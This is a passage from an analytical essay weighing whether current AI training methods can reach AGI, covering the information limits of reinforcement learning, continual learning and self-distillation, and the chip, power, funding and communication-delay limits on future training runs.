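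His conclusion instead depends partly on how he defines AGI. In 2020 he required a system that makes no "silly" mistakes. He said he would largely agree with a less sceptical colleague if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average. In the 2025 essay he requires AGI to do everything a human can, including economically meaningful physical work. He argues that robot learning also follows scaling laws, but that data from the physical world costs too much to collect, so robots will have limited impact.

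This makes AGI harder to reach, but it also creates a problem for his argument. He says that physical work makes up the largest part of the economy, but also that most of the unsolved problems in robotics aren't worth solving. In his view, factories are already automated, and sewing sleeves onto T-shirts or folding laundry isn't worth much. If he is right, a system could fail at all the remaining physical tasks without losing much economic value. But if those tasks are valuable, companies have a reason to pay for the data he thinks is too expensive.

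If AGI means a system that matches people at most cognitive work, it needs no robot body, so the argument about robots doesn't apply. Dettmers himself expects a lot from such systems. In January 2026, a month after his essay, he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. He and Fu debated their essays that month on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Fu said agents had become useful even for writing GPU kernels, among the hardest programming jobs in AI. They still disagreed about how much further hardware could take AI, but both thought people should already be using agents in their work.

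## Whether present training can produce learning from scarce experience

A laboratory with unlimited chips can still run short of experience to train on. It can generate millions of coding exercises, but a model that took over a new employee's job would get only as much experience in its first year at the company as she would. Anyone who expects present methods to reach AGI has to explain how training on plentiful tasks will produce a system that can learn from so little experience.

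### One bit per attempt

RL extracts very little from any single attempt. If the reward is only a pass or a fail, an attempt yields at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Dwarkesh Patel, writing on the website of his Dwarkesh Podcast, uses the standard formula for the average information in such a result:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of passing. At p = 0.5 the result is worth exactly one bit. If the model passes 1% of the time, a pass is worth 6.6 bits but is rare, and a fail is worth only 0.014 bits because it is no surprise. The average is about 0.08 bits. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula, so a million tokens of work earn no more feedback than ten.

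Hard tasks also cause a practical problem. If a model attempts a task 16 times with a 1% chance of passing each time, there is an 85% chance that every attempt fails, which leaves the training program with no success to reinforce.

Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information models get from reinforcement learning (RL) and from pretraining. In pretraining, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token of text, which is the information needed to pick one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits late in training, when the model can already guess most of what comes next. In RL, the model gets at most one bit per attempt at a problem, for whether it succeeded. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote some 12,000 tokens for each contest problem,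 so it got less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. On software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that a model might write a million tokens before it gets its one bit. RL on such tasks would then provide roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates the returns to RL from charts that OpenAI published for its early reasoning models, o1 and o3. On a mathematics contest, 100 times more RL training raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more inference compute per question raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concludes that RL training has to grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in inference compute, rounding up from about 4,000 for o1 and 7,000 for o3. Combining this with other researchers' estimates of how inference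 trades off against pretraining, he estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL training.

Scaling up RL at first added little to total training compute because RL was such a small share of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total by about 9%. Once the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought laboratories were close to that point, with perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability left before RL became too expensive to scale.

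Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord reads his slopes off a few points on charts without proper axes, and that better algorithms can make the slopes steeper. Models have improved a great deal since Ord wrote, but laboratories rarely publish how much RL they use, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from higher returns on RL or from using more of it.

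The best public measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments. Their main series trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 of them held back for testing. They fitted the pass rate R to the RL compute C with an S-shaped curve:

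R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B is the steepness. B was about 2 for the best recipe, so the model goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain as compute grows ninefold. Further compute adds very little.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely matched the results out to 100,000. They also found that recipes differ in their ceilings as well as their speed. Doing the last step of the model's arithmetic at higher precision raised one recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, so what RL achieves depends heavily on the starting model.

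This doesn't refute Amodei's claim that RL gains are log-linear. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, and the ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. A laboratory that adds new kinds of task gets a new curve. But the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve shows how fast a model learns one kind of problem and is much weaker evidence of whether the skill carries over to others.

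In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the scores from the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350. With mathematics alone, the scores stayed closer to the straight line. When they added 5,000 coding problems, the scores levelled off and the S-curve fitted better. Predictions were reliable for mathematics up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but less reliable for coding and planning. They also note that Meta has reported log-linear gains for its Muse Spark model, though only in scores on the training tasks.

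### Why bits of reward don't measure ability

RL has improved models a lot, which is surprising if it provides only a millionth as much information as pretraining. Part of the explanation is that a bit of information can be very useful or almost useless. Many of the bits in pretraining are about details such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, while the few in RL are about whether the model completed its task.

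A little information can also be enough when the model already has the ability. Suppose a model can approach a type of problem in eight ways, tries each equally often, and only one works. Identifying the right one takes three bits, since 2³ = 8. Those three bits could raise the model's success rate from one in eight to nearly 100%.

Cheng and colleagues found signs of this kind of selection. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers the model gave before RL with 16 it gave after. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the 16 earlier ones. RL may have taught the model new strategies, or it may only have made rare ones more common.

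After RL, the model usually did better on a single attempt at a mathematics problem but worse when given 1,024 attempts, because selection during training had suppressed some strategies that occasionally worked. But on a planning task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, RL raised single-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

Ord accepts most of these cautions. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and he says that his information argument may be much weaker than it first appears. Scoring partial success would raise those limits. A narrower worry remains about tasks that the model almost never completes, where nearly every attempt fails and RL has few successes to reinforce.

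### Tasks that a laboratory can rerun

A checkable reward is no use if the model can't make enough attempts. In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a task has to be repeatable as well as checkable. For a coding task, a laboratory can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software with a feature missing and compare what they did. It can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers get round this by building imitations of common websites and applications, but for now that takes a lot of labour.

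Much valuable work can't be simulated. Patel's examples include starting a business, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed to see which decision mattered. An agent that learns only from results would get about one bit of information from each campaign.

Patel's main evidence is computer use, where a model looks at a screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. He thinks progress there has been slow compared with coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. The best-known benchmark, OSWorld, tests models on tasks in ordinary desktop software. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic's score had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. That isn't slow, but Amodei also said that computer use wasn't yet reliable enough, which was holding back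 deployment. In June 2026 the full-completion score on the benchmark's successor, OSWorld 2.0, was 20.6%. The two benchmarks have different tasks, so their scores aren't comparable, and the most capable models of 2026 came out after June. Still, a system that finishes a fifth of its tasks is far from able to take over someone's computer work.

Computer use is an imperfect test of Patel's theory because he mentions other reasons it could lag. Models see much less good visual data than text in pretraining, and an hour of video fills about a million tokens of context. But his theory predicts that computer use should improve quickly once AI systems can write faithful copies of Gmail or Slack by themselves. If that doesn't happen, repeatability wasn't the main obstacle.

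### From checkable tasks to the rest

No laboratory plans to build a simulator for every job, so the scaling view depends on skills learned on checkable tasks carrying over to other tasks. Amodei's evidence that they carry over is unpublished, and METR's outside tests found that models were much weaker on tasks where success takes judgment.

Public experiments show that transfer happens but is hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to two models, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. Both got better at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Adding coding problems made Qwen better at coding but did not improve it on every other task. These are small models, and a frontier laboratory trains on a far wider range of tasks, which Amodei thinks makes the difference. The other tasks were also benchmarks with scores. Transfer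 to work that nobody can score is harder to study because improvement is harder to measure.

Ord expects RL to produce depth without much breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen, so an improvement in one area usually came with improvements elsewhere. He predicts fewer of these unexpected improvements as RL replaces pretraining as the main form of training.

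Patel sees a hint of the same problem in Amodei's explanation of why models get worse when their input is very long. Amodei told him that developers may have trained the models on shorter inputs than they later handle. Patel asks why office tasks would prepare a model to run a business if skills don't carry over from short inputs to long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was describing a technical limit that longer training inputs might remove, so his remark is weak evidence about transfer in general.

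In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel makes a better argument, based on what laboratories spend money on. They spend heavily on teaching models to use particular programs, such as Excel, which is pointless if models will soon learn on the job. If they won't, AGI isn't close. Patel accepts that it's cheaper to teach a common skill, such as using a web browser, once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately, but he says most jobs are full of skills specific to one workplace. He recalls a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, and an AI researcher who said this would be easy to train for. But another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a human assistant can adapt without anyone building a training programme for her.

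### Why new lessons damage old ones

Ideally, an agent that learned such things while working would store them in its weights, where it stores what it learns in training. But training a network on new material can erase what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same weights contribute to many skills, and when the training program adjusts them to improve a new skill, nothing in the calculation protects the others. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and that it still happens in large language models. People avoid the worst of it partly because one region of the brain, the hippocampus, records new memories quickly, while another, the neocortex, changes slowly.

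As partial remedies, developers can mix old training data with the new, or use low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares low-rank adaptation to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for changing a recipe but not for turning the book into a motorcycle manual.

Avoiding forgetting may not be the right goal. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) question the common assumption that a system learning over a lifetime should end up like one trained on all its tasks together. If a company moves to a new database, an employee who remembers the old one perfectly and keeps using its table names causes problems.

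### Keeping lessons in the context

The simplest way to avoid forgetting is to leave the weights unchanged and rely on in-context learning, which works with very few examples. Amodei concedes that he finds it puzzling that models need trillions of words in training when people don't. He suggests that training partly does what evolution did for humans, since a network starts from random weights and a baby's brain doesn't. On this view, a person learning a job should be compared with a model learning in context, which models already do quickly.

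But the context takes up memory. To avoid recomputing everything for each new token, the chips keep a record of every earlier one, called the key-value cache. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the record has two lists of 1,024 numbers in each of 80 layers, at two bytes a number:

80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes ≈ 320 KB per token

A million tokens therefore need about 320 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the model's own weights take up.

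Newer designs store less. DeepSeek-V3 replaces the two lists with a single compressed one of 576 numbers, which comes to about 70 KB per token over its 61 layers, or 70 GB for a million tokens. Storing the numbers at 8 bits instead of 16 would halve that, and in some models most layers keep only recent tokens. But a layer that keeps every token still needs more memory for each one. Patel suggested to Amodei that six months of work might take 10 million or 100 million tokens. At 70 KB each, 100 million tokens would need 7 terabytes for a single worker.

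### Amodei and Patel on learning at work

Patel's video editors learn his tastes and what his audience likes over several months. He asked Amodei when an AI system would be able to do the same. Amodei answered that a sufficiently capable model would look up the earlier interviews, read what people said about them online, study the history of edits, ask the staff questions, and then do the job. It wouldn't need six months, because it could quickly read a million words, which would take a person days or weeks.

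Amodei's best example was coding. A new engineer may need months to understand a company's code, but a model reads it into its context and starts work. He said that a lack of experience at the company was not high among the complaints he saw about Anthropic's coding agent. Patel replied that code is a special case, because programmers have already written down most of what a newcomer needs to know. He had tried for years to use language models to pick the best clips from a transcript. They did about a seven-out-of-ten job, and he could not help them improve as he would a person.

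Each point is right about some jobs. Reading can replace experience when the knowledge is written down, but when it consists of reactions nobody has recorded, the agent has to collect them one by one, so it matters how long it can keep them. Amodei thinks it can keep them in the context, and describes making contexts longer as an engineering problem with no obstacle in principle. He also said there was a good chance that Anthropic or someone else would solve continual learning within a year or two.

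Patel thinks a model's lessons have to go back into its weights. An ever-growing record takes a lot of computing resources, and he argues that forgetting detail is part of learning, because compressing experience forces a learner to find the general pattern. Llama 3's weights hold only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, while its context record holds about 35 million times as much per token. These figures compare storage space and, like bits of reward, don't measure knowledge directly. Patel also thinks discarding the experience is wasteful. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's compute goes to running models for users, and that almost none of that work improves the model.

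Some deployed systems already learn from their users, but they learn only simple things. Patel's example is the coding tool Cursor, whose autocomplete model learns from more than 400 million requests a day. Every request teaches it whether programmers accept a suggestion. One company's quirks would have little effect on a model trained on that much data, and one company alone doesn't produce enough data for this kind of training.

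### Copying lessons into the weights

On-policy self-distillation is the method Patel finds most promising. It uses a model's quick learning in context to train its weights:

1. The model works with someone for a long session, and a record of everything it sees stays in its context.
2. The training program sets up two versions of the model. The teacher has the record of the session, and the student doesn't.
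3. The student attempts a task like those that came up at work.
4. At each token the student writes, the program works out what probabilities the teacher would have given to every possible next token.
5. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
6. After enough tasks, the student behaves roughly as if it remembered the session, and the developer can delete the record.

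The quantity to reduce is

loss = Σₜ KL(student's probabilities at token t ‖ teacher's probabilities at token t)

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. Suppose the session showed that a company's current sales table is called "orders_v2". When the student starts to write a database query, it gives that name a probability of 5%, and the teacher gives it 90%. If everything else goes to the old name, "orders", the KL at that one token is about 2.9 bits. The correction is also aimed at the exact place where the student goes wrong.

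This needs no automatic checker, so it could work for jobs that can't be scored for RL. "On-policy" means the student trains on its own attempts. Patel thinks this produces small, well-aimed changes that do less damage to other skills than training the model to reproduce the whole session.

The method is weaker when the student makes a mistake early in an attempt, because the rest of the attempt follows from that mistake and the teacher's advice on how to continue is less useful. Patel mentions a fix in which the teacher rewrites the rest of the attempt. A more basic limit is that the student can learn only what the teacher picked up in the session. If the teacher drew the wrong conclusion from its week at work, the method will train that conclusion into the weights too.

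Google has tried changing the model's design instead. *Transformer* describes two of these designs. Titans adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, and Nested Learning gives a model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. The largest test model built on Nested Learning had 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said such models were probably "just making the model forget a little bit less."

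Patel's most speculative suggestion is that a model could write its own simulation of a workplace and practise in it. EfficientZero did something like this for Atari games. After two hours of real play, it could probably beat a human novice who had practised for the same time, because it played dozens of imagined games for every real step. But an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and a model that practised in an inaccurate simulation would learn the wrong way to do the job.

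### What the tests show so far

Most benchmarks can't detect learning on the job because they reset the model after each question. Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, describes, runs each system twice over a sequence of related tasks. In one run the system keeps its experience, and in the other it starts afresh each time. The difference is its gain from experience:

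gain on task t = reward with experience − reward without it

This separates learning from initial ability, since a strong model can score well without learning anything. The tasks cover six areas, including poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, sales forecasts and queries to an unfamiliar database. Conditions change partway through. For example, the database gets new column names, and a system has to discard what is out of date and keep the rest.

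In the first results, plain in-context learning had the highest total reward and compared well on cost. More elaborate systems for managing notes and memories did worse and cost more. These results give Amodei's view some support, but the sequences were only of medium length, and the group hadn't yet tested methods that change the model's weights.

The failures are also a warning for self-distillation, because a student trained to copy these agents would have learned their mistakes. One agent forecast sales too high, lowered its forecast too far, and then went back to its original error instead of settling in between. Another dismissed relevant evidence in its notes as belonging to a different study.

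In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), Anne Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods, some of which change the model's weights. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and gave every method the same compute budget at each stage. In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology, with 500 training examples for each. They tested it on all three tasks after every stage.

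Methods that only rewrite the model's instructions produced fast gains that were quickly lost. One of them, GEPA, improved by almost 40% during the finance stage, then fell nearly back to its starting point once training moved to biology. Only SDFT, a self-distillation method, ended with scores on all three tasks at least as good as before training. Methods that compress the context produced hardly any learning on the new tasks.

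Their second experiment tested whether the model could update facts that had changed while retaining those that had not. They collected both kinds by comparing Wikipedia snapshots from November 2025 to February 2026. Self-distillation struggled to replace outdated facts. Ordinary RL adapted best, but noisy rewards easily disrupted it. In a third setting, an agent's earlier actions in a web application shaped its later tasks. A written playbook and ordinary fine-tuning each helped at every sequence length, but success still declined as the sequences got longer.

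The difference between the first two results partly reflects how Harrington and colleagues set up SDFT. Their teacher was the model from the previous stage, which pulls the student towards its earlier outputs. This protects old skills but slows corrections. In the version Patel describes, the teacher is first given the new information, so it might do better at updating facts. These experiments also used hundreds of examples per stage, whereas a person at work might get three.

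### Observations that would decide the matter

The most direct test would put an agent in one workplace for six months, on work its developer had not trained it for, and update its weights as it learned. A second copy would do the same tasks with fixed weights, keeping only its context and notes, and a third would start afresh every day. The judges would not know which copy had done the work. If the copy with fixed weights kept improving into the sixth month, Amodei would be right that long contexts are enough. If it levelled off after a few weeks while the first copy kept improving, Patel would be right that the weights need to change. If neither did much better than the third copy, present training would still lack a way to learn from scarce experience, however good the models were on their first day.

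The workplace should change during the test, as the database does in Continual Learning Bench, because otherwise an agent that only repeats what worked before can look experienced. The developer should also check at the end whether the agent still has its old skills. The number of corrections matters as much as the final result, because an agent that needs a thousand reminders to learn a client's preferences hasn't learned them as an employee would.

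A laboratory could test transfer by publishing a curve like the one Khatri and colleagues fitted, but using scores from long projects that it kept out of training and that experts judged blind. A steady rise would support Amodei's claim about generalisation far better than another contest score. Laboratories' budgets would also provide evidence, because if models really learn new software as they use it, companies should stop paying people to build practice versions of it, except for the few programs that nearly everyone uses.

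## Whether chips, power and money can keep growing

People who expect scaling to produce AGI assume that laboratories will keep getting more computing power, whether they spend it on pretraining or on RL. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, is the most detailed public forecast of whether they can. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and the largest runs used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years at that rate would give

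5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP,

or about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Epoch concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible by 2030.

For each possible limit, Epoch estimated the supply in 2030 and the share one developer could put into a single run, roughly a quarter for power and chips. It assumed the run would last two to nine months. It counted chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a GPU from 2022) that would do the same amount of arithmetic.

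| Limit | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power was the tightest limit, followed by chips. Epoch was least sure about data. It estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters, which takes about 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. To reach a higher figure, Epoch added images and video, but nobody knows how much those would improve a model's reasoning. Epoch left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars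 that the hardware for such a run would cost.

### Power

To estimate how much power the 2030 run would need, Epoch started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s, each of which needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and networking are included, or 27 megawatts in all. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and the run to last three times as long:

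27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

Epoch expected American data centres to grow from about 40 gigawatts of capacity to 90, of which other uses would take 60. If the largest company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and used 80% of its share for one run, it would have about 8 gigawatts. That is enough, but small changes in the growth rates would remove the margin.

The company would probably have to spread the run over several sites, which would need to exchange updates only once per batch. Epoch calculated that even around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, the distance would delay each exchange by only about 0.11 seconds. Sending the updates themselves takes longer, but companies can shorten that time by laying more fibre, which is cheap compared with the chips.

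So far the sites have grown faster than Epoch expected. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. Epoch's September ranking put it at about 946 megawatts, so it had nearly reached the bottom of the 2030 range four years early. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, it will pass 5 gigawatts, the top of the range, in the second half of 2028.

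Total power demand is a bigger worry than demand at any one site. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026. A month later, Amodei told Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts that year and that the figure was roughly tripling annually. By his mental arithmetic, that would mean about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. 300 gigawatts is over 60% of the power that the United States generated on average in 2023. Epoch AI thought that supplying American data centres with much more than 100 gigawatts would take an unprecedented effort. Other countries can supply some of the power, but it's hard to see how the tripling could last until 2029.

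Delays are a bigger obstacle to building power plants than money. Epoch estimated that a developer who paid for new gas plants, including equipment to capture their carbon, would add about 20% to the cost of its H100s. By 2030 this would rise to about 40%, because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more efficient. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but new plants in the US wait about five years on average for a grid connection. Transmission lines take about ten years, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Texas has also paused approvals for new connections. A developer can avoid part of the wait by generating power on site, though a gas plant still needs a pipeline.

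### Chips, packaging and memory

After a factory makes a processor for an AI chip, another plant has to mount it on a base with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging. In 2024 Epoch identified packaging and memory as the bottlenecks. Silicon was plentiful. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, would need only about 5% of the capacity of one of its advanced production lines to make two million H100s. If TSMC used all its most advanced lines for AI chips, and packaging and memory kept up, Epoch thought the largest possible training run would be about ten times bigger.

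Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30% to 100% annually, and each year's chips to be 44% faster than the previous year's, which implies that the computing power sold each year would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold annually. It now finds that this figure grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is within the expected range. Some evidence suggests that growth is still slowing, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant, and buyers may simply have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

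Google's chips account for a growing part of the supply. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Together, these chips had the computing power of two million H100s, equal to 13% of the total AI computing power reported in The Decoder's article in January.

Memory is still scarce. SK Hynix, which led the market for high-bandwidth memory in 2024, expects a shortage to last through 2030, though a memory maker has reason to encourage customers to order early. Scaling can continue during a shortage, because supply can grow quickly even while it remains below demand at the current price. But memory makers got much of their early growth in high-bandwidth memory by switching production lines from ordinary memory, and they can switch each line only once.

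A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one laboratory can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must reach 100 million. It was just over 15 million in January 2026, so at 2.5-fold annual growth it would reach 100 million in early 2028. The chip forecast therefore looks sound, and if anything cautious, provided growth doesn't slow much in the next two years.

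### Money

In February 2026, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital projects that year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). By the spring, these three and Microsoft together planned to spend about $725 billion, 77% more than they had spent in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. Amazon and Alphabet have raised their plans since then.

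Four more years of 77% growth would take the total to about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of the roughly $60 trillion that Epoch AI estimates the world pays in wages each year. Investors might put up that much if AI were already doing a large share of the world's paid work, or were clearly about to, but they are unlikely to do so if it only offers better chatbots.

The companies' own cash will cover less of the growth from now on. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending by the four and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing it, they will have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, which gives outside investors more say over how long the growth lasts. Even so, Epoch judged in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Investment in computing infrastructure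 had doubled to 1.4% of American GDP by early 2026, and that share could plausibly double again, but not many times.

### Amodei's purchasing problem

In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei why, if Anthropic expected a country of geniuses in a data centre within a few years, it wasn't buying as much computing power as it could get.

Amodei answered that a company has to order data centres one or two years before it can use them, so it has to guess its future revenue. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and stood at roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Amodei said that if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of computing on that basis and revenue came to only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save it from bankruptcy.

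The table compares this order with a smaller one of $200 billion a year, an illustrative figure. It ignores all other costs.

| What happens to revenue | Revenue at the end of 2027 | After paying $1 trillion | After paying $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold a year | $1 trillion | $0 | +$800 billion |
| Grows fivefold a year | $250 billion | −$750 billion | +$50 billion |
| Reaches $1 trillion a year late | $100 billion | −$900 billion | −$100 billion |

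With the smaller order, the company makes money in two cases and might persuade investors to cover the loss in the third. With the larger order, it goes bankrupt unless everything happens on schedule. Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough to do well if growth was strong, but not enough for the full tenfold growth.

This caution can delay AGI even if nobody doubts the method. Suppose everyone agreed that $1 trillion of computing would produce AGI and that AGI would easily repay the cost, but the revenue was equally likely to arrive in the first year or the second. A company with $100 billion of existing revenue, and investors willing to cover a loss of another $100 billion, could safely order $200 billion of computing. If it ordered the full trillion, it would have a 50% chance of going bankrupt, so it orders a fifth of what it needs. If it can then triple its computing each year, it reaches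 the full amount about 18 months later than if it had ordered everything at the start.

Underestimating demand also slows research. In Amodei's simplified model, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing, using half to serve customers and half for training. Customers pay it $150 billion, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. If more customers turn up than it expected, serving them takes chips away from training, so the company becomes more profitable but has less compute to build the next model. This may have happened in 2026. In May of that year, Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

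Patel objected that a real country of geniuses could start its own companies if existing ones were slow to hire it, and could work on improving AI in the meantime. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing to run one. He thought Amodei's purchases made more sense for someone who believed AGI was hard and still a long way off. Amodei replied that the extra computing would help less than Patel supposed, because returns are logarithmic. Raising the share used for training from 50% to 70% gives only 1.4 times the training compute, and the money might be better spent on engineers. He added that $10 trillion of computing couldn't be produced by mid-2027 anyway.

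Amodei's caution is reasonable for a company of Anthropic's size, whatever one thinks of his timelines, but it applies less to the industry as a whole. Amazon and Google could cover a bad year's losses from their other businesses. A company that buys too much can also rent the excess to a rival. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of SpaceXAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1. Renting works only if the other companies haven't also bought too much. If all of them expected AGI in 2027 and it came in 2029, they would all have spare capacity to rent out at the same time.

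### Communication delay within one run

A developer with unlimited chips and power would still face a limit on how large a training run it could finish in a given time, because some steps must happen in sequence. The program can't start on a batch of text until it has adjusted the weights using the previous one. Within a batch, more chips can share the work of each layer of the model, but no layer can start until it has the output of the layer before it.

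The developer could get through the data in fewer steps by using larger batches, but beyond a certain size this stops helping. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of how the weights should change, and a larger one gives a better estimate. Once the estimate is good, improving it further gains little. One proposed formula for the progress made in a step is

progress = maximum ÷ (1 + b_noise/b)

where b is the batch size and b_noise is the critical batch size. At b = b_noise, the step makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times larger makes 91% of it, so ten times the work buys only 1.8 times the progress.

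Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, worked out what this implies. In their simplified model, each layer takes two matrix multiplications on the way forward and the equivalent of two more steps on the way back, so

shortest possible run = (tokens ÷ batch size) × layers × 4 × delay per multiplication

One estimate assumes a delay of 9 microseconds to start a calculation on a chip and pass the result to other chips. With 100 layers, one batch then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months is enough time for about 2.2 billion batches. At 4 million tokens a batch, that is 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model with 430 trillion parameters. Such a run takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and adding more chips would not make a larger run possible in three months.

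Efficiency would fall long before that point. When more chips share a matrix multiplication, each gets a smaller piece. If a piece is a cube with side n, the arithmetic grows with n³ but the data the chip moves grows with n². Halving the side therefore doubles the data moved per operation. An H100 working at 8 bits needs pieces about 900 numbers on a side to keep its circuits busy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100s and found that utilisation fell noticeably above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Above that size, a developer can still speed up the run by adding chips, but each added chip speeds it up less.

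| Hardware | Run size at which utilisation starts to fall (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s with 2024 networks | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Delays cut to a tenth | 10²⁹ |
| The fastest links extended to every chip | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |

These thresholds are rough, because they depend on the square of batch size divided by the number of layers. If developers could double the batch size without losing progress per token, the thresholds would quadruple. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the best batch size grows slowly as training compute increases. Researchers at DeepSeek found that it grows faster, and using their result raises the first threshold in the table from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. Models with fewer, wider layers would also raise the thresholds, but in 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on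 how much performance such models lose.

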